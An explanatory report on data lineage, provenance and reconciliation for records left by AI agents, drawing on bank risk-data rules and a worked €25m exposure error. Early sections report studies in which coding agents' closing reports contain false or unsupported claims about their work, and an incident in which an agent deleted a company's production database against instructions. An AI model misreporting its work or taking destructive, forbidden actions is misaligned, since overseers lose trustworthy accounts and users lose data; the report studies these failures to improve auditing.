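# Lineage and provenance of records made by AI agents, with evidence from bank risk-data rules

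## Bank risk data and the records AI agents leave

Data lineage describes where a data item came from and how it moved and changed before its final use. Provenance is broader and also covers the activities that produced the item and the parties responsible. Large banks have worked on both since 2013, when an international committee of supervisors set out how banks should gather and report risk data. AI agents now create a similar need because they carry out long chains of actions with little human involvement and leave behind files, database entries and messages that people and other programs rely on.

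*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" to mean that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it works and afterwards. Banks' methods for risk data are one possible way to achieve this. Banks have more than a decade of experience with these methods, and much of it has been disappointing.

### AI agents, harnesses and logs

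An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop. The model reads the task and produces text, often with a chain of reasoning. The text usually contains a tool call, a request for outside software to do something such as read a database or send an email. The result or error message becomes part of the model's next input, and the model chooses again. The loop stops when the agent judges the task finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands, and an agent may pass part of the job to other agents.

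The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software that runs the agent. It supplies the model's input, executes its tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats the harness and model as one system for testing because neither acts alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products, chosen for wide use and high autonomy.

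The harness usually also writes the agent log, a time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a log can hold: instructions, the model's responses and reasoning, tool calls and their results, and details such as timestamps and error codes. An entry can be quite short. In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the entry for one email gives an identifier, the agent's version, the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient, a digital fingerprint of the attachment and the time to the second.

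### Three records of the same work

An agent's work leaves three kinds of record: the data it produces or changes, the log of what it did, and its own account of what it did, typically a closing message to the user. These are easy to confuse because all three reach people as text on a screen. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The log would show whether the agent made a booking call and what the call returned.

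Kirgis and colleagues point out that two runs can produce identical outputs after very different steps, so the data alone cannot show how the agent worked. The agent's own account of its work is the easiest record to read but the weakest evidence. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) stress that the harness records tool calls as they happen, while the agent writes its own report. They compared the two records in a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls. A closing report referred to about one action in eleven. Part of that gap comes from the measure, which credits each claim with at most one action, so a sentence covering ten file reads counts as one. The share was no lower in sessions that later needed human correction, so a report that left out most actions did not signal trouble.

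Agents' reports can contain errors as well as omissions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection against the records of the preceding work. In 162 of them, or 37.24%, they found at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a database that lacked some of its tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the change ensured the tables would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine had discarded every database command because each began with a comment. The log would have shown that the agent edited the code, but the agent's claim about the effect of that edit was wrong.

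These figures come from coding agents, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for agents that handle bank data. The reason for caution applies to both, because in each case the agent is reporting on its own conduct. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a reader can check an overclaim against the agent's own tool records, without outside knowledge.

An agent's confession, like its report of success, needs to be checked against the log. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS during a routine task, despite instructions against destructive commands. The agent later wrote an admission, which may well have been accurate, but the company would still need the log to confirm it.

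A log deserves more trust than an agent's own account of what it did, but not complete trust. According to Zhao, a record's value depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The team that operates an agent often also controls the harness and its log.

### Why bank supervisors wrote BCBS 239

Banks faced a similar problem in the financial crisis that began in 2007. A bank's exposure to a borrower is the amount it stands to lose if the borrower fails to pay. A large bank may have lent to one company through several subsidiaries and in several currencies, and may also have traded derivatives with it. These deals are recorded in different computer systems, which may identify the company differently. To calculate its total exposure, the bank has to find every deal, convert the amounts to one currency and add them up. In 2008 banks needed these totals within hours, because some of the institutions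 that owed them money were close to collapse.

For *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of supervisors from seven countries, asked twenty large financial firms to assess their own practices. Two-thirds of the firms rated themselves only partially able to estimate their exposures to other institutions within hours. One firm could add up its exposure to a single large counterparty (the other side of its deals) within a day, but in autumn 2008 it faced a dozen or more counterparties of concern. The supervisors blamed fragmented systems and too much compilation by hand, and some trades never entered the firms' main exposure models. They also judged the self-assessments too positive overall, which is relevant to coding agents' closing reports because those are self-assessments too.

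A year later the Senior Supervisors Group (2010) found that some firms still took days or weeks to add up their exposures accurately and completely, and that few could do it within one business day. Mergers had left banks with several systems that classified data differently, and many firms filled the gaps with spreadsheets. The failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008 had shown that banks also needed totals for each legal entity within a group. Few could produce them, because banks had built their systems around lines of business.

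In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, called for common expectations for banks' risk data and a deadline for meeting them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, better known by its document number, BCBS 239. In its press release of 9 January 2013, the Committee said it issued the principles because many banks, including some of the world's largest, had been unable to add up their exposures and identify concentrations "fully, quickly and accurately". The Committee uses "aggregation" to mean defining, gathering and processing risk data so that a bank can compare its performance with the risk it is willing to take.

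BCBS 239 contains 14 principles in four groups.

| Group | Principles | What the group asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and infrastructure | 1 Governance; 2 Data architecture and IT infrastructure | Oversight by the bank's board, and systems that work in a crisis as well as in normal times |
| Risk data aggregation | 3 Accuracy and integrity; 4 Completeness; 5 Timeliness; 6 Adaptability | Correct, complete and current data that staff can regroup to answer new questions |
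| Risk reporting | 7 Accuracy; 8 Comprehensiveness; 9 Clarity and usefulness; 10 Frequency; 11 Distribution | Reports that match the data and reach the right people in time to act |
| Supervision | 12 Review; 13 Remedial actions and supervisory measures; 14 Home/host cooperation | Supervisors who test banks, make them fix faults and work with their counterparts abroad |

The first eleven principles address banks and the last three address supervisors. The Basel Committee wanted banks to meet the aggregation and reporting principles at the same time, and accepted trade-offs only in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent request about an unfamiliar risk. Global systemically important banks are those whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. Those that the Financial Stability Board named in 2011 or 2012 had until January 2016 to comply, and those named later had three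 years from their designation.

BCBS 239 is not itself a law, and some countries never wrote it into their rules. Adoption has been slow, with two of 31 banks fully compliant according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). The Committee reaffirmed the principles in a January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026).

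### A €25m error in an exposure figure

Suppose a bank asks a team of AI agents to compute its exposure to one corporate borrower. The Basel Committee describes the use of AI for aggregating risk data as still in its early stages, but the figure itself is ordinary. Exposure to a large corporate borrower is the first item in BCBS 239's list of critical risks, for which a bank must be able to produce totals quickly in a crisis.

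The bank keeps its loans to this borrower in three systems. System A holds €420m, system B holds $300m (€270m at 0.90 euros to the dollar) and system C holds €110m. The correct total is €800m. While preparing the data, one agent mistakes a €25m loan in system A for a duplicate and deletes it. The team then adds up the remaining loans and reports €775m.

| Source | Correct amount | Amount after the deletion |
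|---|---|---|
| System A | €420m | €395m |
| System B ($300m at 0.90) | €270m | €270m |
| System C | €110m | €110m |
| Total | €800m | €775m |

The conversion and the sum done after the deletion are correct, and each input matches the current data in its system. The team might report in its closing message that it removed a duplicate and computed the total, and a reader would have little reason to object.

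The error is about 3% of the total. Under BCBS 239, a misstatement of this size may count as material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the figure. If the bank had capped its lending to this borrower at €790m, the report would show €15m of room when the bank was already €10m over the cap.

Four terms describe records that bear on such an error, and people often use them loosely.

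- A log is a time-ordered record of events, written as they happen. The harness's entry for the agent's delete call, with the loan's number and the time, belongs to a log.
- An audit trail is a linked set of records that lets an outsider follow one action from its beginning to its effect and check it against the rules. For the deletion, it would join the log entry to the instruction the agent was following, to any approval a person gave, and to the resulting change in system A.
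- Data lineage, which the Basel Committee describes as the traceability of data from its origin to its final use, follows the figure. It leads from €775m back to €395m in system A, $300m in system B and €110m in system C, with the exchange rate on the way.
- Provenance adds the activities and the responsible parties to that path. It would include the fact that a particular agent altered system A before the calculation, and the name of the unit that answers for that agent's work.

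Six months later, a credit officer at the bank may have to rely on the old figure or may have begun to doubt it. The loan is no longer in system A. The agents have finished their run, and if the officer asked the same model for its reasons, it would write a new account, with the same weakness as the PocketOS confession. A human analyst who had made the same mistake might at least remember the two loans that looked alike. But under BCBS 239, memory is not enough even for people. Where staff apply expert judgement to incomplete data, supervisors expect documentation clear enough for an independent reviewer to follow the process and the criteria. The agent also made a judgement when it decided that two loans were one. Some legislators have begun to require logs from AI systems, but a duty to keep a log does not ensure that the officer can find the answer in it.

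To discover the error, the officer needs some sign that €25m is missing from a total that adds up. Explaining it requires the delete call, the information available to the agent at that moment, and the person or unit that allowed it to delete loans. The officer could do either without the other. A borrower's repayment on a loan that the bank no longer lists would reveal the gap but not its cause. Even a perfect log could leave the error undiscovered, because the delete call could be among thousands of others that nobody has a reason to read.

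## Data lineage: tracing a reported figure to its source

A credit officer who doubts the €775m figure would use data lineage to work back from the report towards the loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) defines lineage as information about how data move and change "from front (capture) to end". Capture is the point where an item first enters the bank's systems, for instance when staff book a loan.

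The guide lists six uses for this information:

- judging whether data quality controls are sufficient and sit at the right places in the flow
- finding connections between data definitions and classifications
- checking that a field still matches its definition and the reporting requirements after a system has loaded or transformed it
- identifying the data needed for an unplanned report
- tracing an error to its source in good time
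- letting validators, including external ones, follow the data

The officer needs lineage to trace an error, but most of the list concerns work a bank does before anything goes wrong. The guide sets out the ECB's minimum expectations under existing law and creates no new legal duties.

A lineage map between systems would show that the exposure figure draws on systems A, B and C, so the officer would know where to look. The ECB asks for lineage at the more detailed level of data attributes, which in practice often means the columns of a table. An attribute-level map would show that the bank takes the outstanding amount from system B, multiplies it by the exchange rate and adds the result to the borrower's total. It could reveal that someone had converted the dollars twice or not at all.

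Even an attribute-level map does not show individual loans, because it describes how the bank treats a whole column. The map is therefore the same for the wrong figure of €775m as for the correct figure of €800m.

People also trace lineage in two directions. Backward tracing runs from a figure to its sources and helps to find the cause of an error. Forward tracing runs from a source to everything calculated from it and shows what an error affected. The officer would trace backward from €775m to system A. Once the bank knew about the deleted loan, it would trace forward from system A. The same loan might also affect the bank's capital calculation and its provisions for bad debts, which would stay wrong if the bank corrected only the exposure report.

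### How a bank builds a lineage map

A bank begins by choosing the figures that matter most. The ECB wants the scope to include internal risk reports that inform decisions, published financial reports, reports to supervisors and the main risk models. Each bank selects its own key risk indicators but must include those that compare its risks with the limits it has set. Exposure to a borrower with a €790m cap would probably qualify.

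For each indicator, the bank then identifies the critical data elements, which are the items that directly or significantly affect its value. In the exposure example, these are the loan amount, the currency, the exchange rate and the borrower's identifier. The identifier is not part of the arithmetic, but a loan with the wrong identifier is left out of the total.

Next, staff map every step between capture and report. They record where a program extracts data, how it transforms the data and where it loads the result. Each entry needs the input fields, the output field and the rule that connects them. Filters matter as much as formulas because a rule that removes duplicates or skips small loans can change the total without appearing in the final sum.

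The map also needs definitions and owners. "Exposure" might mean only the money a borrower has already drawn, or it might also include credit they could still draw. A shared dictionary specifies which meaning applies, and under the ECB's guide the data owner looks after the dictionary entries and the lineage.

Finally, banks have to keep the lineage current, because a merger, a new loan product or a software upgrade can change the path that data take. The ECB expects a central data governance team to take part in such changes and an independent validation team to assess the lineage regularly.

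### Maps by hand, from code and at run time

The oldest way to trace a figure is to ask people and write down the answers. A map made this way can cover anything that staff know about, including paper forms and figures that colleagues email. But it depends on memory, and it goes out of date when a programmer changes a rule without telling the person who keeps the map.

Software can instead derive lineage from the code that processes the data. In *LINEAGEX*, Zhang, Miao and Wang (2025) present a tool that reads queries in SQL, the standard database language. It breaks each query into its grammatical parts and works out which source columns feed each output column, without running the query. They built it because existing tools either added work to query execution or were not accurate enough. Banks also have scripts in other languages, and language models may help read them. *Schema Lineage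 Extraction at Scale* (2025) tested eight models on tracing a column back through such scripts, which it sorted into three levels of difficulty.

Code shows what a program would do, but not whether the bank ran that version on a given day. Recording lineage at run time fills this gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how OpenLineage, the dominant open standard, does this. A "job" is a named process, such as the exposure calculation, and a "run" is one execution of it. Each run reads input datasets and writes output datasets. The software that executes the job sends an event when a run starts, completes or fails, and can attach details such as the links between input and output columns. A storage layer keeps the events, and a query layer lets users trace the lineage in either direction. An enforcement layer can use the lineage to apply a source's access restrictions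 to all data derived from that source.

Absa, a South African bank, developed Spline to record lineage at run time from Apache Spark, a system that spreads large computations over many machines. Absa names BCBS 239 as one reason for the project. It also wanted to let business analysts check whether programs followed the rules the analysts had supplied.

Run-time tools also miss some lineage. *Capturing & displaying data transformations with Spline*, from the American bank Capital One, notes that Spline records lineage only when a program writes data. In its example, a program joins two tables, saves the result to a file and displays some rows on the screen. Saving the file triggers the capture. If the program had only displayed the rows, Spline would have recorded nothing, even if somebody had then copied a number from the screen into a report.

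| Method | Basis | What it could miss in the exposure example |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Staff knowledge and documents | Any step that changed after the last update |
| From code | Queries and scripts | The deletion, because it was not part of the calculation code |
| At run time | Events from programs as they run | The deletion, unless the delete call also produced an event |

An OpenLineage event for the delete call might still name only the loan table, not the loan. Finer records take more resources to collect. *Beyond Sparks* (Schabasser, 2025) evaluated a tool for fine-grained lineage in computations that run across several machines, and found that it handled even large volumes of data efficiently, but only under certain conditions.

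### A framework for credit-risk models

Di Maria, Frasca and Girardi (2026), in *Bridging RDARR and credit risk models*, apply these steps to the models banks use to estimate credit losses. All three work at UniCredit, an Italian bank, but write in their own name. They concentrate on models whose results determine how much capital a bank must hold. Regulators have long imposed strict data quality rules on these models, so many of the necessary controls already exist. The paper argues that banks often lack a way to follow data from source systems through the model to the final report.

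One approach sorts a large bank's credit models into five families and tests each against four criteria, such as whether its results enter supervisory reports. A family that meets at least one criterion is in scope. All five qualify, so the test does little to reduce the work at a large bank. Lineage starts at the authoritative source, including the first controlled point of entry, and ends at the output that people use for decisions or reports.

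With the path in place, the bank can attach controls to it. The framework has four kinds:

- Technical controls compare the number of records from month to month and look for missing values, duplicates and values outside a permitted range.
- Functional controls check that the data make sense as risk data, for example that key values agree between tables.
- Model-specific controls look for shifts in the variables that a particular model uses.
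- Output reconciliations compare the results with other reports.

Most models share the same first layer of raw data, so the bank can build the technical and functional controls for that layer once.

In the exposure example, the technical controls might not help much. Loans leave a bank's books every month as borrowers repay them, so one missing record would hardly stand out in a count. A search for duplicates would find nothing, because the agent had already deleted the loan it mistook for a duplicate. Comparing the total with an outside record would be more likely to reveal the missing loan.

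The framework also covers what data elements mean, which a map of data movements can't show alone. In one example, a column called "Exposure Amount" contains the value €1,000,000. The value is the data element, and its attributes include the unit (euros), the format (two decimal places) and a description (the counterparty's total outstanding exposure on the reporting date). These attributes keep a reader from mistaking euros for dollars. But regulators and accountants may measure exposure differently, so the bank needs separate entries for the regulatory and accounting amounts. Each critical data element therefore has a business term that everyone in the bank can understand, a more precise definition for the specific process, and a physical field in a database.

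Di Maria and colleagues suggest measuring how well lineage works by the share of recorded data errors whose cause the bank can fully trace. If a bank records 120 errors in a quarter and can fully trace 96, it scores 80%. The measure would be useful to an auditor, but it counts only errors that somebody has noticed, so a bank could score 100% while the €25m was still missing from its exposure report.

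The evidence for the framework is thin so far. The paper applies it to a hypothetical model and describes the compliance grades as illustrative. In its tables, lineage moves from "not compliant" to "fully compliant" once the bank has taken the prescribed steps, but this change is not based on data from a real bank. The paper calls for case studies.

### Why-, where- and how-provenance

Bank lineage usually follows columns. Database researchers have worked on the harder problem of tracing a result to individual records, such as the deleted loan. For the results of database queries, *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, the source data that influenced the existence of a result, from where-provenance, the places from which the query extracted the data.

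*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) illustrates both with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query returns the agencies that offer boat tours. The result includes BayTours, which has two boat tours, one in Santa Cruz and one in Monterey. Its agency record together with either tour record is enough to include it in the result. Each such set of records is a "witness", and the why-provenance of BayTours consists of its two witnesses.

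Where-provenance identifies the cell from which a query copied a value. For example, the agency name HarborCruz comes from a cell in the table of agencies. If a programmer rewrote the query to take the name from the table of tours, the answer would be the same, but the where-provenance would point to a different cell. So when a bank rewrites a program, its lineage map can become wrong even if no reported figure changes.

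Neither kind fully describes how a query combined the records. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced how-provenance for this purpose. They label each source record with a token and calculate with the tokens alongside the data. Multiplication means that the query used records together, and addition means that it had alternative ways to reach the result. In one of their examples, two rows of an answer have these expressions:

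Row 1: 2r² + rs

Row 2: 2s² + rs

The term 2s² means that the query can produce the second row in two ways that each use record s twice. A plain list of contributing records would contain r and s for both rows. But if r turns out to be unreliable, setting it to 0 reduces the first expression to 0, so the first row loses all its support. The second expression becomes 2s², so the second row still has support.

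Totals need a further step, because deleting a record usually changes a total without removing it. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, show that listing every total that could remain after every possible set of deletions can require exponentially many entries. They attach a token to each amount inside the sum instead. For a department with salaries of 20, 10 and 15, the total becomes:

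p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15

The symbol ⊗ pairs each amount with its token. A token of 1 keeps its record in the total, and a token of 0 removes it. The total is 45 when all three tokens are 1, and it falls to 30 when only p₃ is changed to 0.

The same method fits the bank's exposure. Let x stand for the €25m loan, a for the other loans in system A, and b and c for the loans in systems B and C. In millions of euros, the correct total is:

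a⊗395 + x⊗25 + b⊗(300 × 0.90) + c⊗110

With every token at 1, this gives 800. Setting x to 0 gives the reported figure:

775 = (420 − 25) + 300 × 0.90 + 110

The agents calculated the total after the deletion, so provenance that began with their calculation would contain only the terms for a, b and c. It would look exactly like the provenance of a correct total for a borrower who had never taken out the €25m loan. The "− 25" appears only if the bank treats the agent's clean-up as a step in the data flow and records the loans as they stood beforehand. The ECB's definition would cover that step because it starts at capture, but a lineage tool attached only to the final calculation would miss it.

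Cheney and colleagues distinguish two ways of computing provenance. A lazy system works it out on request from the source data, the result and the query. This adds no work while the query runs and requires no change to existing programs, but it fails if the source data are gone. An eager system records extra information as the data move, which takes time and storage but lets it trace a result even after the source data are gone. Six months after the exposure report, a lazy system could not recover the deleted loan from system A. An eager system could help the officer only if it had started recording before the agent's clean-up.

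### Spreadsheets and manual overrides

These methods work best when data move through software the bank controls, but much risk data has not moved that way. The ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018) describes extensive use of Excel and staff who moved data between systems by hand, correcting and completing the data as they went. Because of these manual processes, banks could not always trace problems to their cause. The ECB also found that banks relied too heavily on paper printouts, scanned documents and PDFs.

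A figure can be right or wrong whether or not it can be traced. Suppose an analyst at the example bank remembers the deleted loan and types €800m over €775m in a spreadsheet. The figure is now correct, but its lineage ends at a cell that contains a number and no formula. The lineage would end the same way if another analyst typed €775m over a correct €800m.

An override depends on someone's judgement, so tracing it requires a record of the reason and the people involved. The ECB found good practice at banks that logged why a change was necessary, who requested it, who made it and who approved it. In its 2024 guide, the ECB accepts manual workarounds for a time if banks document and control them, for example by having a second person check each change. Steps that materially affect data quality should eventually move into systems that keep an audit trail. Banks should also keep an overview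 of the spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves.

The agent's deletion is more like a manual override than a programmed transformation. No rule in the calculation required the agent to remove that loan, so a bank would need the same details about the deletion as about an analyst's correction. Replacing spreadsheets with agents would therefore leave the problem of undocumented judgement, although a harness can at least log each change automatically.

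### The ECB's lineage exercise and the remaining difficulties

As part of the review it launched in 2016, the ECB tested lineage by tracing two credit-risk data points at each of 25 banks from their original source through the chain of processes and applications. It also took account of the controls along the way. The ECB wanted to see how well banks managed data over its whole life and to find the causes of quality problems.

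The ECB's 2018 report does not name the two data points or give separate results for them. It concludes that none of the 25 banks had fully implemented BCBS 239, but that finding covers much more than lineage. Two data points are also a small sample. Failure to trace them would have revealed a real weakness, but a bank might have traced both and still have had no usable lineage map for most of its other figures.

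In January 2026, after discussions with supervisors and the industry, the Basel Committee still described lineage as a challenging part of BCBS 239. It cited old systems, scattered data and lineage that keeps changing. Banks also had trouble finding suitable commercial tools, and tracing and maintaining lineage took a great deal of work. These problems make each other worse. For example, old systems may not produce the events that run-time tools need, so staff have to map those systems by hand, and hand-written maps are the hardest to keep current.

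The Committee suggested that banks secure money for automated tools by showing the business benefits of lineage, such as lower costs. Thirteen years after BCBS 239, supervisory pressure alone had apparently not persuaded every bank to pay for these tools.

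## Reconciliation: finding bank records that are wrong or missing

Lineage that starts at the agents' calculation does not include the €25m loan, because the loan's record had already been deleted. To notice that the loan is missing, the credit officer needs a second record of the bank's lending that the deletion did not affect.

Banks call comparing two such records reconciliation, which the Basel Committee defines in BCBS 239 as "comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences". Explaining the differences can take longer than comparing the records. Two large systems rarely agree exactly, and many differences have harmless causes, such as one system recording a repayment a day later than the other.

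### The rules in BCBS 239 and the ECB guide

Under Principle 3, on accuracy and integrity, banks should produce reliable risk data by largely automated means to reduce errors. Controls over risk data should be as strong as those over accounting data. Banks should also reconcile risk data with its sources, including accounting data where appropriate.

Under Principle 4, on completeness, banks should capture all material risk data across the group, including exposures that are not on the balance sheet, such as a guarantee to pay a customer's debt if the customer fails to. Supervisors expect banks to measure how complete their data are, and to identify and explain any exceptions. Identifying exceptions is difficult because, although a bank can list a subsidiary that it knowingly left out of a report, it can't list a loan that it doesn't know is missing.

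Under Principle 7, which covers the final step, banks should reconcile their reports to the underlying risk data. In the exposure example this check would pass, because the report and the data both total €775m. Choosing which records to compare therefore matters as much as comparing them.

In section 3.5 of its 2024 guide, the ECB expects data quality controls from the front-office systems, where staff enter deals, through to the final reports. It also expects periodic reconciliation with accounting and finance records and with any external sources the bank uses. It expects banks to set tolerance levels for data quality and to have a documented process for breaches. The guide does not prescribe a percentage, so each bank has to choose and defend its own.

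### From two records to a corrected loan

Suppose the example bank also keeps a general ledger, the central accounting record of what it owns and owes. When the bank paid out the €25m, its payments system posted the loan to the ledger directly. The agent could delete the loan from system A but had no access to the ledger.

Before comparing the two records, staff check that both cover the same date and borrower and use the same definition of exposure. They then calculate a control total, a sum taken from one record to check the other. Here, the control total from the ledger is €800m.

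| Lending system | Ledger | Report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | €420m | €395m | €25m |
| System B | €270m | €270m | €0 |
| System C | €110m | €110m | €0 |
| Total | €800m | €775m | €25m |

The difference is a break. As a share of the ledger total it is:

25 ÷ 800 = 3.125%, or about 3.1%

If the bank's tolerance is 1%, it accepts differences of up to €8m without further work. This break is three times that limit, so somebody has to investigate it.

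The table narrows the search to system A. To find the loan itself, staff need a matching key, an item that identifies the same loan in both records. Suppose the ledger lists twelve loans from system A and the system now lists eleven. Matching them by loan number leaves one ledger entry unmatched. Under BCBS 239, banks should use single identifiers or unified naming conventions across the group, which makes this matching possible. Without a shared number, staff might have to match loans by amount and date, and could then mistake two similar loans for one, as the agent did.

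An unmatched entry shows that the records disagree, but not which of them is wrong. If the borrower has repaid the loan, system A is right and the ledger is out of date. To find out, staff look for a repayment in the bank's payment records, read the loan contract and perhaps ask the borrower to confirm the balance. Here they find a valid contract and no repayment, so they conclude that system A is missing the loan.

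The bank should then restore the loan in system A. If staff only added €25m to the report, they would have to add it again next month, and other calculations would stay wrong. If the bank needs the right total before it can repair the system, the ECB accepts a manual workaround under the same controls as other overrides.

The ECB expects the bank to record the break in a register of data quality issues. The entry would give the error's severity, its root cause, its quantified effect on risk figures, the repair deadline, and the date the repair took effect, with evidence. Staff can get the error's size and location from reconciliation, but they would need the agent log or another record of the change to find the root cause.

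Some breaks stay open for months. The ECB expects banks to allow for this by adding a margin of conservatism to their assessment of how much capital they need where poor data may understate risk. In January 2026, the Basel Committee similarly suggested more caution with risk figures where a bank knows that its aggregation has shortcomings.

### Tolerances and errors that cancel out

A tolerance keeps staff from having to investigate trivial differences. If the ledger converted system B's $300m at 0.91 instead of 0.90, it would show €273m, and the €3m gap would reflect only a different exchange rate. But a tolerance also lets real errors through. Had the agent deleted a €6m loan, the break would have been 0.75% of the total, and nobody would have had to investigate it.

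A single percentage tolerance also works poorly for lending limits. If the report showed €785m when the true figure was €791m, the €6m error would be within tolerance but would hide a breach of the bank's €790m cap. Under BCBS 239, banks should consider more than the size of an omission when they judge whether it is material, which suggests a stricter rule for such cases. A bank could narrow the tolerance as a borrower approaches the limit.

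Errors can also offset each other. Suppose system A had lost one €25m loan and recorded another €25m loan twice. System A and the ledger would both total €800m, and their loan counts would agree. Only matching loan by loan would show that one ledger entry had no matching record in system A and another had two. Control totals are easy to run every day, but they can't replace matching by key.

### When both records share a faulty source

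The procedure worked because the ledger had its own entry for the loan. Many banks could just as well build the ledger balance from the lending systems, with a program that copies the balances across each night. In that case the deletion would reach the ledger too:

| | Independent ledger | Ledger copied from system A |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger total after the deletion | €800m | €775m |
| Report total | €775m | €775m |
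| Break | €25m | €0 |

The second reconciliation finds no difference, which shows only that the nightly copy worked. Staff may mistake this for evidence that €775m is right. Adding a third or fourth copy of system A would not help them check the figure.

Under BCBS 239, banks should strive for a single authoritative source for each type of risk, and they should also use reconciliation to find errors. Having fewer sources reduces conflicting figures and the work of explaining them, but it also leaves fewer records that could expose a mistake in the authoritative source. The bank's accounts can expose such mistakes, but only if their entries are recorded independently of that source.

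Lineage can show whether two records are independent. If the ledger balance traces back to system A, the bank knows it needs something else to compare, such as its payment records or a statement from the borrower.

### Occurrence and completeness

Auditors test a record of events separately for occurrence (whether each recorded event happened) and completeness (whether each event that happened was recorded). They test occurrence by tracing entries in the record back to evidence of the events, and completeness by tracing from evidence of events to entries in the record.

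| Test | Where the auditor starts | What the auditor looks for | Error it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | An entry in the record | Outside evidence of the event | An invented or duplicate entry |
| Completeness | Outside evidence of an event | The entry in the record | A missing entry |

For an occurrence test, an auditor could pick loans from system A and ask for the signed contract behind each one. All eleven remaining loans would pass, but the test would miss the deleted loan because it is no longer in system A. For a completeness test, the auditor would start with signed contracts or outgoing payments and look for the matching loan in system A. The €25m payment would have no matching loan.

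A reconciliation that matches every item in both directions performs both tests at once, as far as the two records allow. If the outside evidence is incomplete, such as a list of contracts with gaps, some missing loans will stay hidden. Occurrence is easier to test because the record supplies the list of things to check. The same imbalance affects agent logs, where an auditor can look up every recorded tool call but needs another source to find an unrecorded one.

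### How some large banks reconcile risk data

In its 2023 progress report, the Basel Committee describes practices that supervisors observed at unnamed large banks. One bank created central systems for its risk data and reconciles them every day with the systems that supply them. It moved data into the new systems in controlled steps and is replacing manual checks with automated ones as it retires old software. Daily reconciliation helps a bank find errors sooner. In the exposure example, it could have revealed the mismatch the morning after the deletion, if the comparison used an independent record.

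A second bank focuses on adjustments that staff do not make at source. It documents and traces the material ones and reviews them in monthly meetings, where staff can ask why a correction keeps recurring.

The most detailed case concerns counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay. These exposures can change within hours when markets move. The bank combines several controls:

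- It monitors each transfer of data from the supplying systems to the risk systems, under written agreements about delivery that it strictly enforces.
- It reconciles the data and then runs a variance analysis, with each check designed to build on the previous one instead of repeating it.
- It corrects missing or wrong data through a formal process in a dedicated application, which also handles problems that the data's suppliers have reported.
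- Committees review the issue logs and the level of manual adjustment, and pass serious problems up to the chief risk officer.

In variance analysis, a bank compares a figure with its earlier values and asks for the reason behind a large change. This can catch some errors that reconciliation misses. If the ledger copied its balances from system A, the two records would agree at €775m, but both would have fallen by €25m overnight without a repayment. Variance analysis would not catch a loan that never entered the bank's systems, because the total would never have changed.

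The Committee does not report how many errors these controls found or missed, so the cases are stronger evidence of what careful banks do than of how well the controls work.

### JPMorgan's missing surveillance data

Large banks watch their own and their clients' trading for signs of market manipulation. Software scans records of orders and trades and raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern, so it can't raise an alert about an order if it never receives the record.

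In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined JPMorgan Chase Bank $250m. The OCC found in its *Consent Order* that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues worldwide. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined the parent company about $98.2m for failings in the same monitoring program between 2014 and 2023, which brought the total to $348.2m.

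Two months later, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, imposed a $200m penalty on the group's securities firm but credited half of that for the payments to the other two agencies. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024), the cause, which the firm admitted, was that JPMorgan had not configured some data feeds to deliver complete records to its surveillance systems. On one US market, the systems missed more than 99% of order messages from 2014 to 2021. The firm said most of the missed messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that traded through its access to the exchange.

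JPMorgan had a reconciliation process that checked every quarter whether some of its order and trade data had reached certain surveillance systems in full. But it exempted the feeds that came directly from exchanges, because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. Even if an exchange's own records were perfect, some of them might never have reached JPMorgan's systems. The exempted feeds had the best outside records for a completeness test, which would have looked for each of the exchange's messages in the surveillance system.

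JPMorgan had an independent record available but did not compare it. In the exposure example, by contrast, a comparison would take place but would show no discrepancy, because the records share a source.

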